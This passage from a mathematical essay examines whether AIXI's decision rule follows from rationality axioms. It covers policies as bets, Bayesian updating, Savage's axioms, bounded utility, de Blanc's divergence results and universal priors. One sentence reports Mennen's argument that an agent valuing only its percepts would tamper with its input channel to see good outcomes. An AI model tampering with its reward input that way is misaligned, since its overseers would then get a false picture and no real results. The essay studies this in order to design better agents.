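for the remaining percepts $j_t,\dots,j_T$, given the history so far and the actions still to come. As with bets that are void unless it rains, Sunehag and Hutter define the agent's preferences at this point by conditioning on the past.

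These propositions don't guarantee that the agent's probabilities for different policies are consistent with each other. Suppose an agent looks out of the window today and decides tomorrow whether to carry an umbrella. It might assign probability 0.3 to rain today if its policy is to carry the umbrella tomorrow, and 0.6 if its policy is to leave it at home. This breaks none of the axioms, but no environment could match these beliefs, because an environment's response depends only on the history and the current action.

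We can exclude such beliefs with a further condition. If two policies take the same actions along some partial history, a ticket that pays 1 if that history occurs must be worth the same under either policy. The probabilities for all policies then come from a single rule that gives the chance of each percept after each history and action. Someone who regards their own plans as evidence about the world might reject this condition. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines three values for a policy: action-evidential, policy-evidential and causal.

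### Policies as bets on the environment

If we start with a class of environments, the umbrella problem doesn't arise, because each environment is already a rule of the right kind, and so is any weighted average of environments. As in the heaven and hell example, a policy $\pi$ is then a bet on which environment is the true one, with its values $V_1^\pi, V_2^\pi, V_3^\pi, \dots$ as the payoffs. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$, no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bet is bounded.

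An agent prefers $\pi$ to $\pi'$ if it accepts the difference between their lists. If it meets the four axioms on bounded bets and the repaired condition on truncations, it has weights $w_k \ge 0$ that sum to 1, and it strictly prefers $\pi$ whenever $\sum w_kV_k^\pi > \sum w_kV_k^{\pi'}$. It must therefore choose

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \sum_k w_kV_k^\pi,$$

which is AIXI's rule. In a stochastic environment, $V_k^\pi$ is itself an average over random rewards, so the derivation assumes that the agent values a lottery with known chances at its mean. Deterministic environments don't need this assumption.

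Discounting guarantees that a best policy exists, even though there are infinitely many policies. Two policies that act alike for the first $n$ steps differ in value by at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$ in every environment, and there are only finitely many ways to act in those steps. The agent can therefore build a best policy by fixing its first steps, then the next steps, and so on, with no loss of value in the limit. In their first paper, Sunehag and Hutter assume only that the total reward is finite, which is not enough. If stopping at step $n$ earns $1 - 1/n$ and never stopping earns nothing, every policy that stops is worse than one that stops one step later.

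When two policies do well in different environments, the weights can determine which one the agent prefers. Let policy A earn 1 in environment 1 and 0 in all the others, and let policy B earn 0 in environment 1 and 0.9 in all the others. The table compares them under three kinds of belief, where $L$ is a Banach limit.

| Belief | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights $2^{-k}$ | 0.5 | 0.45 | A |
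| All weights zero, value given by $L$ | 0 | 0.9 | B |
| Half of each | 0.25 | 0.675 | B |

The third agent has weights $2^{-(k+1)}$. If a designer puts these weights into AIXI's formula, she gets 0.25 for A and 0.225 for B, so she builds an agent that chooses A, whereas the original chooses B. Half of the original agent's belief is unattached, but any unattached share above 1/19, or about 5 per cent, is enough to make it prefer B and produce the same discrepancy.

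### Choosing again after an observation

An agent that picks a policy at the start and carries it out never needs to update its beliefs, because the policy already specifies an action for every history. Updating matters if the agent chooses afresh at each step, but the axioms don't connect its choices at different times. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with pointing out in 1967 that betting arguments have the same limitation.

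In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter connect bets to policies through a separate principle, *time consistency*. An agent watches a sequence of bits and guesses the next few, and its reward depends on both the guess and the truth. If it guesses the string $y$ and the next bit matches the first bit of $y$, Definition 14 requires it to stick to the rest of $y$ when it faces the same rewards, restricted to the sequences that are still possible. According to Theorem 15, a time-consistent agent that starts with the probabilities $\rho$ must, after seeing $x$, choose its guesses by the conditional probabilities $\rho(\cdot \mid x)$.

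Read literally, Definition 14 is too strong even for an agent that updates by conditioning. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.1 to 00, 0.4 to 01 and 0.25 each to 10 and 11. A correct guess earns 1, and the guess 00 also earns 2 if the first bit is 1. The agent guesses 00 because that guess is worth $0.1 + 0.5\cdot 2 = 1.1$, more than any other. If the first bit then turns out to be 0, the agent can no longer earn the extra reward, and the next bit is four times as likely to be 1 as 0. The agent should therefore change its guess to 01, but Definition 14 forbids this.

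Without the extra reward, the agent guesses 01 from the start, and Definition 14 requires it to stay with 01. But after a first bit of 0, the remaining rewards are the same in both versions, so the agent would have to make two different guesses in the same situation. No agent that starts with these probabilities can satisfy the definition as written.

The remedy is to apply the definition only when all guesses earn the same in the cases that the new bit rules out. Economists build this restriction into their version, *dynamic consistency*. *Inertial Updating* (2023) states it for acts written $fEh$ and $gEh$, which may differ if event $E$ occurs but have the same result $h$ if it does not. The agent's preference between two such acts before it learns whether $E$ occurred should match its preference between $f$ and $g$ after it learns that $E$ did. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage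 in a conditional world*, derived expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms that include this one. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating, and add that people who treat a long problem as a single choice made in advance implicitly assume it.

With the restriction in place, Theorem 15 has a short proof. Let $x$ be the first bit, and take any rewards for guessing the bits that follow it. Extend these rewards to a problem that the agent faces before it sees $x$:

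- If the sequence does not begin with $x$, every guess earns 0.
- If it does begin with $x$, a guess that begins with the other bit incurs a heavy penalty.

At the start, the agent picks the guess $y$ beginning with $x$ that has the largest $\sum_{y'} r(y,y')\rho(y')$, where $r(y,y')$ is the reward for guessing $y$ when the truth is $y'$, and the sum runs over sequences beginning with $x$. By time consistency, it makes the same guess after seeing $x$. Dividing the sum by $\rho(x)$ doesn't change which guess is best, and it turns each $\rho(y')$ into the conditional probability of $y'$ given $x$. The same argument applies to every later bit. The proof doesn't assume that the agent's later choices obey any of the four axioms.

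As with conditional probability earlier, the argument doesn't constrain the agent's beliefs if $\rho(x) = 0$. *Inertial Updating* calls this a major drawback of the standard model. The case $\rho(x) = 0$ can't arise if the agent gives positive weight to every environment in its class and the true environment belongs to the class.

For policies, Sunehag and Hutter apply the same principle to environments. The agent drops the deterministic environments that are inconsistent with its history, and the rest keep their relative weights. If the weights are $2^{-k}$, ruling out environment 1 leaves $1/4, 1/8, \ldots$, which become $1/2, 1/4, \ldots$ after rescaling. A stochastic environment's weight is also multiplied by the probability of the history in that environment.

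Conditioning makes unattached belief more important as the agent learns. Suppose only 1 per cent of its belief is unattached, and the other 99 per cent follows the weights $2^{-k}$. If experience refutes the first ten environments and no others, the unattached share becomes

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\cdot 2^{-10}} \approx 0.91.$$

This belief was too small to reverse the agent's choice between A and B before the agent learned anything, but it now dominates almost every decision. A designer therefore can't safely ignore a small unattached share.

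An agent that conditions correctly can also seem to break Bayes' rule if it considers more environments than an observer has in mind. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) analyses agents that don't fully trust the stated source of a signal. An agent with degree of trust $\tau$ replaces the stated probability $\sigma$ of a signal in each state by $\tau\sigma + (1-\tau)\rho$, where $\rho$ here is the signal's probability if it arises some other way. Take $\tau = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.1$ in both of two states. If the stated probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the agent uses 0.73 and 0.37, so the signal still favours the first state by almost two to one. If they are 0.02 and 0.01, the agent uses 0.028 and 0.019, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. The rare signal therefore changes the agent's beliefs less, although both signals have the same stated ratio.

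When an agent updates its beliefs by conditioning and discounts by a constant factor, the policy that was best at the start remains best after every history that had positive probability. If some such history allowed a better continuation, the agent could have gained by including it in the original policy. Galanis describes dynamic consistency and the requirement that past events that did not occur no longer matter as the basis of backward induction, which solves a long problem starting from its last step.

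An agent with correct beliefs can still change its plan if its aims shift. Suppose an agent plays a thousand games of Pac-Man but, for lack of computing power, only maximises its score in the current one. It sees no reason to explore in the first game, though exploring would help in the other 999. In their 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter regard their strict axioms as suitable for an agent that can optimise its plan for its entire life.

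### Bets that no task offers

In the same paper, Sunehag and Hutter claim that AIXI, "and only agents of that form", satisfies the strict axioms. They define AIXI with strictly positive weights, but the axioms also allow an agent to give some environments zero weight. For an infinite class, the claim also needs the condition on truncations. Even for two environments, the choices that a task involves differ from those that the theorem requires.

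Suppose three policies are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) in two environments, and an agent chooses the third. No probability weights on the environments can explain this choice, because one of the first two policies always has an expected value of at least 0.5. Yet neither of them beats the third in both environments. The agent does break the axioms, because preferring the third policy to the first means accepting the bet (−0.6, 0.4), and preferring it to the second means accepting (0.4, −0.6). Together these bets lose 0.2 in either environment. However, the agent carries out only one policy, so it never holds both bets, and nothing in the task corresponds to their sum.

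If the agent can toss a coin, we can criticise its choice without adding up bets. It could let the coin decide between the first two policies and expect 0.5 in each environment, which is better than 0.4 in both. More generally, suppose that in a finite class no random mixture of policies does better than a given policy in every environment. The differences between the mixtures and that policy form a convex set that contains no sure gain, so a hyperplane separates it from the sure gains. The hyperplane's coefficients, scaled to sum to 1, are probabilities under which the given policy is best. In an infinite class, the argument yields a probability that may be only finitely additive.

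A single task can therefore justify acting as if one had some prior, but it usually doesn't determine which one. An agent that chooses A over B in the earlier example must give environment 1 a weight of at least 9/19, or about 0.47, if its probabilities are countably additive. We learn nothing about how it divides the remaining weight among environments 2, 3, 4 and so on, since each policy earns the same amount in all of them.

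The theorem determines the weights only if the agent has preferences over all bounded lists of payoffs, including lists that no policy produces. In the 2015 paper, rewards are part of the history, so each history has a fixed total reward, and changing the payoffs means imagining a different task in the same world. A designer can create such tasks by running the program with other rewards, but the agent may never face them in actual use.

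Some of the required bets could not be settled even in another task. A ticket that pays 1 if the true environment is number 3 can be settled only if someone finds out which environment is true. This may be impossible, because two environments may give the agent the same percepts and differ only in how they would respond to actions it never takes. Payoffs that depend on histories avoid this problem, and the agent's choices among them can reveal the mixture $\xi = \sum w_k\nu_k$ of the environments $\nu_k$, but not always the weights. For example, suppose environment 3 acts like environment 1 or environment 2, depending on a fair coin tossed at the start. An agent with weights (1/2, 1/2, 0) and one with weights (0, 0, 1) then give every history the same probability under every policy. The two agents therefore assign the same value to each policy in every task and disagree only about bets that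 nobody can settle, so the ambiguity is harmless for a designer.

A recent result on artificial agents also depends on testing one agent with many tasks, but it assumes competence where Sunehag and Hutter assume consistency. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a fully observed environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. Their agent receives goals made up of sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, and for each goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They show that an observer can then estimate from its policy the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

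$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, this is about 0.075. The observer asks the agent to achieve either of two incompatible subgoals, and the agent's first moves show which one is more likely to succeed. Since Richens and colleagues assume the agent is good at reaching its goals, the estimates describe the actual environment. Sunehag and Hutter's agent only has to be consistent, so its choices reveal its beliefs, which may be false.

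The range of tasks matters for policies too. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach at the next step, its policy implies no useful bound on the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the positive result to partially observed environments and to less general agents.

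## Can utilities be derived along with the probabilities, and must they be bounded?

Sunehag and Hutter take their scale of utility from the designer's rewards. Savage had to derive a unit of measurement from the preferences themselves, and the axiom he used to do this conflicts with a countable class of environments.

### Savage's divisibility axiom

Suppose there are only two candidate environments, and an agent would rather stake a prize on environment 1 than on environment 2. Its probability for environment 1 could be 0.51 or 0.99. To narrow the range, we can ask it to compare environment 1 with finer events, such as a fair coin not landing heads three times in a row. Savage's sixth axiom, P6, ensures that fine enough events exist. It states that if the agent strictly prefers act $f$ to act $g$, then for any outcome $c$ we can divide the states into finitely many events such that:

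- the agent still strictly prefers $f$ to $g$ if $c$ replaces the outcomes of $f$ on any one of these events;
- it also does so if $c$ replaces the outcomes of $g$ on any one of them.

For example, if you would like a free holiday, there should be a number of coin tosses so large that you would still take the holiday even if one particular sequence of heads and tails turned it into a disaster.

Let the states be the environments 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $f$ give a prize in environment 5 and nothing elsewhere, and let $g$ give nothing anywhere. If environment 5 has positive probability, the agent strictly prefers $f$. However we divide the environments into events, one event contains environment 5. If we change $g$ to give the prize throughout that event, $g$ gives the prize wherever $f$ does, so the agent can't strictly prefer $f$ any more, which contradicts P6. Environment 5 must therefore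 have probability zero, and so must every other environment.

Savage's axioms can hold on a countable set of states. *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* (Wakker, 1993) gives an example that satisfies all of them, in which the states are the fractions between 0 and 1. The probability of an interval is its length, so the fractions between 0.2 and 0.5 together have probability 0.3, although each fraction has probability zero. If we attached a computable environment to each fraction, the agent would satisfy Savage's axioms but give every environment weight zero. Adding monotone continuity wouldn't help, because it requires the weights to sum to 1. P6 and countable additivity therefore contradict each other when the state space is a countable class.

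### Four ways to keep positive weights

A designer can enlarge the state space so that each state consists of an environment together with an endless sequence of coin tosses. Environment 5 is then an event that can have positive probability and still be divided by the first toss, the second toss and so on. If the coin is fair and independent of the environment, the first $n$ tosses divide the states into $2^n$ events of probability $2^{-n}$ each, which is what P6 requires. However, the agent must then have preferences about bets on a coin that has nothing to do with its task. The new state space is also uncountable. Wakker points out that if every set of states counts as an event, as in Savage's book, and one accepts the continuum hypothesis, then no countably additive probability can satisfy Savage's axioms. One then has to restrict the events to a family closed under complements and countable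 unions. Savage's proof still works under this restriction, but it fails for families closed only under finite unions.

Using infinite histories as states, without a coin, doesn't work for a universal prior, although it looks more natural. For example, suppose an agent only watches a sequence of bits. Some short program prints zeros forever, so the sequence 000… has positive probability under Solomonoff's prior. This sequence is a single history, so we can't divide it, just as we couldn't divide environment 5.

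Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed another solution in 1963. They left the states unchanged and let the outcomes be lotteries with known chances, so an act assigns a lottery to each environment. If the agent is indifferent between getting the best prize in environment 3 only and getting it with a chance of 0.2 in every environment, then environment 3 has weight 0.2. With finitely many environments, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms applied to such acts make the value of an act a sum of separate utilities, one for each environment. A further axiom requires the agent to rank lotteries the same way in every environment that matters to it, so the utility for environment $k$ is $w_k$ times a single utility function.

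This method suits reinforcement learners because a policy in a stochastic environment leads to a lottery over histories, which makes the policy an act of the kind that Anscombe and Aumann describe. However, the method assumes that the agent accepts some chances as given, so it doesn't derive all probabilities from preference. For an infinite class, it also needs a condition on truncations to make the weights add up to 1.

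One can also demand a continuous range of outcomes instead of a fine division of the states. Peter Wakker and Faruk Gul developed versions of Savage's theorem along these lines in the 1980s and 1990s. Wakker's method compares trade-offs. Suppose an agent is indifferent between these bets on two environments, written as dollars in environment 1 and dollars in environment 2:

- (0, 20) and (40, 10);
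- (40, 20) and (100, 10).

In both cases, extra money in environment 1 makes up for getting 10 dollars instead of 20 in environment 2. So the step from 0 to 40 dollars is worth as much as the step from 40 to 100, and we know that 40 dollars lies halfway between 0 and 100 in utility without knowing either probability. Once we have a scale of utility, indifferences between bets give us the probabilities. The method requires the agent's trade-offs to be consistent, so that steps that are equal when measured in environment 1 are also equal in environment 2.

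A designer who only wants the weights can also replace P6 with an axiom that works with indivisible states. Mackenzie (2016) considers judgments of which event is more likely and calls an indivisible event of positive probability an atom. For each atom $A$, his axiom requires three events with no atoms in common, each made up of atoms less likely than $A$ and each at least as likely as $A$. Together with monotone continuity, this guarantees a unique countably additive probability.

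Weights that fall by 10% at each step satisfy the axiom. If $A$ has weight $w$, the next three pairs of environments have total weights of $1.71w$, about $1.39w$ and about $1.12w$. The weights $2^{-k}$ don't satisfy it, because all environments after the $k$-th together weigh only as much as the $k$-th. Comparisons of likelihood can therefore replace a utility scale under some priors with positive weights, but Mackenzie's theorem doesn't cover every such prior.

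### When utility depends on the environment

All these methods assume that an outcome is worth the same in every environment. Suppose a farmer accepts an even bet on a drought. Perhaps he thinks a drought is more likely than not, or perhaps he gives it a probability of only 0.4 but values money twice as much in a drought. In general, let an outcome $x$ have utility $c_k u(x)$ in environment $k$. The expected utility of a bet with outcomes $x_k$ is then

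$$\sum_k w_k c_k\,u(x_k),$$

and only the products $w_kc_k$ influence the agent's choices. We can double $c_k$ and halve $w_k$ (and then rescale all the weights to sum to 1) without changing any decision. Axioms that require the agent to rank outcomes in the same way everywhere don't help, since the farmer prefers more money to less in any weather. The probabilities in Savage's theorem are unique only if we adopt the convention that $c_k$ is the same for all $k$.

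Sunehag and Hutter show how this freedom appears in AIXI's rule. Let $V_k^*$ be the best value that any policy can reach in environment $k$, and assume it is positive. With $p_k = w_kV_k^*$,

$$\sum_k w_kV_k^\pi = \sum_k p_k\,\frac{V_k^\pi}{V_k^*}.$$

The left side is the expected reward under the weights $w_k$. The right side is the expected *share* of the best possible reward under the weights $p_k$. If two environments have best values 1 and 0.01 and equal weights $w_k$, then $p$ is proportional to $(0.5,\ 0.005)$, which rescales to about 99 per cent for environment 1 and 1 per cent for environment 2. An agent that considers the two environments equally likely and maximises expected reward will choose the same policy as one that is about 99 per cent sure of environment 1 and maximises the expected share of the best possible reward.

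With infinitely many environments, the translation can fail. Sunehag and Hutter need an upper limit on the best values to turn expected reward into expected share, and a lower limit above zero for the reverse. Without the lower limit, if $p_k = 2^{-k}$ and $V_k^* = 2^{-k}$, then $w_k = 1$ for every $k$, so the weights have an infinite sum.

The two criteria also diverge when the agent learns, as Sunehag and Hutter briefly mention. To see why, suppose both environments give a reward of 1 at the first step, whatever the agent does. After that, the agent can get at most 1 more in environment 1 and 0.1 more in environment 2, so the best totals are 2 and 1.1. Even weights $w$ correspond to $p = (0.645,\ 0.355)$. From the second step on, policy X gets 1 in environment 1 and nothing in environment 2, while policy Y gets 0.6 and 0.1.

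| Criterion | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step: expected total reward, weights $w$ | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Before the first step: expected share of the best total, weights $p$ | 0.968 | 0.871 |
| After the first step: expected remaining reward, weights $w$ | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| After the first step: expected share of the best remaining reward, weights $p$ | 0.645 | 0.742 |

The first step gives no evidence for either environment, so an agent that updates by conditioning keeps its weights. But the best total reward still available falls from 2 to 1 in the first environment and from 1.1 to 0.1 in the second. For an agent that maximises shares to keep making the same choices as one that uses $w$, its weights on the shares would have to become 10/11 and 1/11. It has observed nothing that justifies this change, so it keeps its old weights and switches from X to Y. It would stay with X if it kept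 dividing by the original best totals. We therefore can't tell from choices made at one time whether an agent's beliefs are $w$ or $p$, but its later behaviour can depend on which of them it updates and on how it measures success afterwards.

### From utilities over histories to rewards

A reinforcement learner's outcomes are histories, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would assign each history a separate utility. Treating this utility as a sum of rewards is a further assumption, though in one sense a trivial one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) notes that we can always define a step's reward as the change in utility it brings. But that reward may depend on the entire history. This is acceptable in principle for AIXI, whose policies depend on the entire history anyway, but most practical methods need a reward that depends only on the latest step.

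Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, obtain such rewards from an axiom called *memorylessness*. If two continuations start from the same state, putting the same past in front of both must not change which one the agent prefers. Now take a single step $t$. The agent ranks lotteries over continuations in the same way with $t$ in front of them as without it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem fixes utilities except for the zero and the unit, so placing $t$ in front can only shift the zero and stretch the unit:

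$$u(t\cdot\tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau), \qquad m(t) > 0.$$

Here $\tau$ is the continuation, $r(t)$ is the reward for the step, and $m(t)$ is a multiplier on everything that follows. A constant multiplier below 1 is the usual discount factor, but the axiom allows a different multiplier for every step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, *additivity*, to get a plain sum, with $m(t) = 1$ at every step. Additivity also applies when the continuations are only part of a larger lottery, where the size of the difference in their utilities matters as well as its sign.

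Bowling and colleagues put the multiplier into the axiom itself. For $m(t) = 1$, their axiom considers two coin tosses:

- heads gives step $t$ followed by history $A$, and tails gives history $B$;
- heads gives step $t$ followed by history $B$, and tails gives history $A$.

The agent must be indifferent between them. It goes through $t$ with the same probability either way, so under the axiom it doesn't care which of the two histories the step delays, even if it much prefers one of them. For other multipliers, the chances are no longer even. They prove that this axiom, added to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, is necessary and sufficient for rewards that depend on the latest step, with multipliers between 0 and 1. If the multipliers may also exceed 1, their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness.

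Researchers disagree about whether multipliers above 1 make sense. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to pairs of a starting state and a policy. He adds three conditions: preferences are dynamically consistent, the distant future matters less and less, and plans for situations that never arise make no difference. He derives the same kind of formula, with a multiplier that can exceed 1 at some steps as long as there is discounting in the long run.

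Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50 respectively. The agent can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. Pitis assigns plausible utilities to four routes that involve jumps and shows that no constant discount factor fits all seven utilities. Rewards that fit the high path and the four routes imply utilities of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, which reverses their order. His axioms allow the original seven utilities, so consistency alone doesn't justify a constant discount factor.

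Some common goals violate the older axioms too. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that maximises one reward provided that the expected value of a second is not negative. Suppose lottery $A$ has expected rewards (0.5, 0), $B$ has (1, −1), and $C$ has (0, 1). The agent prefers $A$ to $B$, because $B$ fails the condition. Mixing each with $C$ in equal parts gives (0.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Both mixtures meet the condition, so the agent now prefers the one with $B$, which violates independence. A designer who wants a taxi to be fast, subject to a limit on expected accidents, therefore can't in general express that goal as a single sum of rewards.

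### Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

A policy in a stochastic environment can lead to infinitely many histories, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Alex Mennen's *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* shows that an agent can satisfy the axioms while valuing every single outcome at 0 and some lottery over infinitely many of them at 1. The axioms only require the value of a finite mixture to be the weighted average of the values of its parts. No finite mixture of single outcomes equals the infinite lottery, so the values of single outcomes don't determine its value. The full construction uses the axiom of choice, as did the Banach limits that gave no weight to any single environment.

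An extra axiom closes the gap. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh state it as a *sure-thing principle*: if every possible outcome of a lottery is at least as good as $M$, so is the lottery, and likewise for "at most as good". They introduce it for uncountable sets of outcomes, but Mennen's example shows that infinite lotteries need it even when the outcomes form a list. Its effect is easy to work out. Let a lottery $L$ yield outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$. Let $q_n$ be the probability of an outcome after the $n$-th, and let $T_n$ be the lottery over those later outcomes. Since $L$ is a finite mixture of the first $n$ outcomes and $T_n$,

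$$u(L) = p_1u(x_1) + \dots + p_nu(x_n) + q_n\,u(T_n).$$

If all utilities lie between two fixed numbers, then so does $u(T_n)$, by the sure-thing principle. The last term therefore tends to zero as $n$ grows, and $u(L)$ is the ordinary expected utility.

If utilities have no upper limit, the same equation leads to a contradiction. We can then choose better and better outcomes with $u(x_i) \ge 2^i$ and give them the probabilities $p_i = 2^{-i}$, as in the St Petersburg game, a bet with infinite expected winnings. Each of the first $n$ terms is at least 1, and the last term is positive because every outcome in $T_n$ is at least as good as $x_1$. So $u(L)$ must be greater than $n$ for every $n$, which is impossible for a real number.

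The same argument works in Savage's theory. P6 ensures that there are events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and his seventh axiom plays the role of the sure-thing principle. Peter Fishburn reported in 1970 that Savage's axioms together imply that utility is bounded.

Someone who wants unbounded utility could reply that they needn't have a preference about a St Petersburg lottery, because nobody will ever offer them one. Sunehag and Hutter in effect allow this reply, because they let the designer choose which bets the agent must judge. But the reply fails for an agent with a universal prior, because its uncertainty about the environment is already such a lottery.

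### Unbounded utility under a universal prior

Number the environments by a computable list and let environment $k$ have a weight proportional to $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $k$. Let $x$ be a bet with payoffs that are never negative, have no upper limit, and are computable from $k$. Its expected value is infinite, by the following argument:

1. For each $n$, a program can go through the list until it finds an environment with a payoff of at least $4^n$. Call its number $k_n$.
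2. To print $k_n$, we need only this search program, which has a fixed length, and the number $n$, which takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits to write in a form that marks its own end. So $K(k_n) \le 2\log_2 n + c$ for some constant $c$.
3. The weight of environment $k_n$ is therefore at least a constant times $1/n^2$.
4. Its term in the expected value is at least a constant times $4^n/n^2$, which grows without limit, so the sum diverges.

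The expected value is infinite even if the payoffs grow slowly. A bet that pays the number of digits in $k$ reaches $4^n$ only at enormous values of $k$, but "1 followed by $4^n$ zeros" is a short description of such a number, and the prior gives very low probability only to numbers with long descriptions. An agent with a universal prior therefore can't put a finite value on any computable, non-negative, unbounded bet.

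Peter de Blanc proved more general versions. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considers an agent that will give an unknown function one input and cares about the function's numerical output. The agent gives positive probability to every computable function that fits its data, and these probabilities never fall below some positive, computable bound. Under these conditions, the expected value of a computable utility function converges if and only if the utility function is bounded. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. If some program can certify arbitrarily high utilities after reading finitely many percepts, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If a program can also do this for arbitrarily low utilities, the expected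 utility of every policy is undefined. The result holds after every finite history, so gaining more experience doesn't make the expected utilities converge.

De Blanc's proof works for any weights with a positive computable lower bound, not only $2^{-K(k)}$. The bound for the $i$-th program could be $2^{-i}$ or lower. Let $B(j)$ be the largest number that any of the first $j$ programs prints before it halts. As in the "busy beaver" problem, no computable function stays above $B$ from some point on. We can turn each of these programs into an environment whose utility is at least the number the program prints. One divided by the lower bound is computable, so $B(j)$ exceeds it for infinitely many $j$. Infinitely many terms in the expected utility are therefore at least 1, and the sum can't converge.

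A forum post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, disputed the theorem by constructing a set of possible worlds for which the sum converges. A reply pointed out that one may not choose the set, because the agent must give positive probability to every computable function that agrees with its data. The post also questions whether any agent could have unbounded utility in a finite universe. A finite universe may limit the utility an agent can actually obtain, but the sum runs over everything the agent considers possible, and a universal prior includes environments of every size.

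When policies have infinite values, comparing them by adding up their differences across environments also fails in general. For every $n$, a short program describes an environment that gives a utility of $4^n$ if the agent's first action is 1 and nothing otherwise, and an equally short program does the same for action 2. If one policy starts with action 1 and another with action 2, the differences between them therefore include arbitrarily large terms of both signs, and the total depends on the order in which we add them.

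De Blanc lists four ways to escape his theorem. One is to let utility depend on something other than the agent's percepts. Mennen, in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, gives an independent reason to want this, arguing that an agent that cares only about its input would tamper with the input channel to observe good things instead of making them happen. But this change doesn't by itself make the sum converge. If the agent values the number of happy people in the world, and a program can compute that number from the description of an environment, the four-step argument above applies unchanged.

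Another is to use a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc's example is an agent that values a sequence of percepts by the length of the shortest program for it. This utility is unbounded, but he says its expected value is finite. That is correct if the $i$-th program has weight $2^{-i}$, but false with the weights $2^{-K(k)}$. Among the $2^{n-1}$ numbers with $n$ binary digits, at least half have no program shorter than $n-2$ bits. Each has a weight of at least a constant times $2^{-n-K(n)}$, because one can describe it by giving $n$ and then its digits. Environments that display these numbers therefore contribute at least a constant times $(n-2)\,2^{-K(n)}$ to the expected utility. The sum over all $n$ diverges, by the same argument as for any other computable, unbounded payoff.

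A third option is to shrink the class of environments. Alternatively, one can keep the class and lower the weights where the stakes are high, as rescaling from rewards to shares does. Suppose the best value $V_k^*$ is finite in each environment but has no upper limit over the class. If we use universal weights for $p_k$ and maximise the expected share of the best value, the sum converges because no share exceeds 1. In terms of rewards, the agent's weights are $w_k = p_k/V_k^*$, so it gives less weight to environments where it could gain more. A critic can fairly object that a large possible gain is not in itself evidence against an environment.

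The remaining option, which de Blanc calls the simplest, is to bound the utility function. AIXI does this by discounting rewards that lie between 0 and 1. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with any *continuous* utility function over histories, meaning one that assigns nearly equal utilities to histories that agree for long enough. They need continuity to guarantee that a best policy exists.

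With finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility function is bounded. If it were unbounded, it would be unbounded among the histories that begin with some particular first action and percept, since there are only finitely many ways to begin. The same holds for the next step, and so on. Continuing this way, we could construct a single history with histories of arbitrarily high utility as close to it as we like, so the function would not be continuous there. A utility function that a program can compute to any desired accuracy is always continuous, because the program can read only a finite part of the history. So de Blanc's problem arises only if there are infinitely many percepts, which he allows, or if the utility function is discontinuous. For example, utility could be $n$ when the first reward arrives at step $n$, and 0 when it never arrives.

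Bounded utility also has a drawback, which people mind most when the stakes are moral. Suppose an agent values saving $n$ lives at $n/(n+1000)$. Saving a million lives for certain is then worth slightly more than 0.999, while a 99.9 per cent chance of saving any number, however large, is worth less than 0.999, so the agent will always save the million. Any bounded utility function that rises with the number of lives leads to choices of this kind at some scale, and a designer can choose only the scale at which they begin.

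## Where do the prior weights over all computable environments come from?

The representation theorem guarantees that a consistent agent has some list of weights over environments, but it barely restricts which list. An agent that gives environment 1 a weight of 0.99 is as consistent as one that spreads its belief over thousands of environments. AIXI with a universal prior gives smaller weights to environments with longer programs. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter tried to derive these weights by placing further demands on the agent's behaviour.

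### Four principles

The agent watches a sequence of bits that a hidden program is printing on some fixed universal machine, the *reference machine*. It has to hand in a program of its own, whose output counts as its prediction, and its reward depends on both programs. Sunehag and Hutter state four principles:

1. Computability: the agent makes its guess by handing in a program.
2. Rationality: its guesses depend on the rewards in a consistent way, as the axioms for bets require.
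3. Indifference: before it has seen anything, its choice between programs depends only on their lengths and on the rewards.
4. Time consistency: if a new bit agrees with the output of the program it chose, and the rewards for the bits still to come are the same, it keeps that program.

Computability determines which alternatives the agent considers, and rationality implies that it has probabilities for them. Indifference sets the initial probabilities, and time consistency, restricted as described earlier, requires the agent to update them by conditioning. The result is Solomonoff's method of prediction, and replacing sequences with environments that respond to actions gives AIXI.

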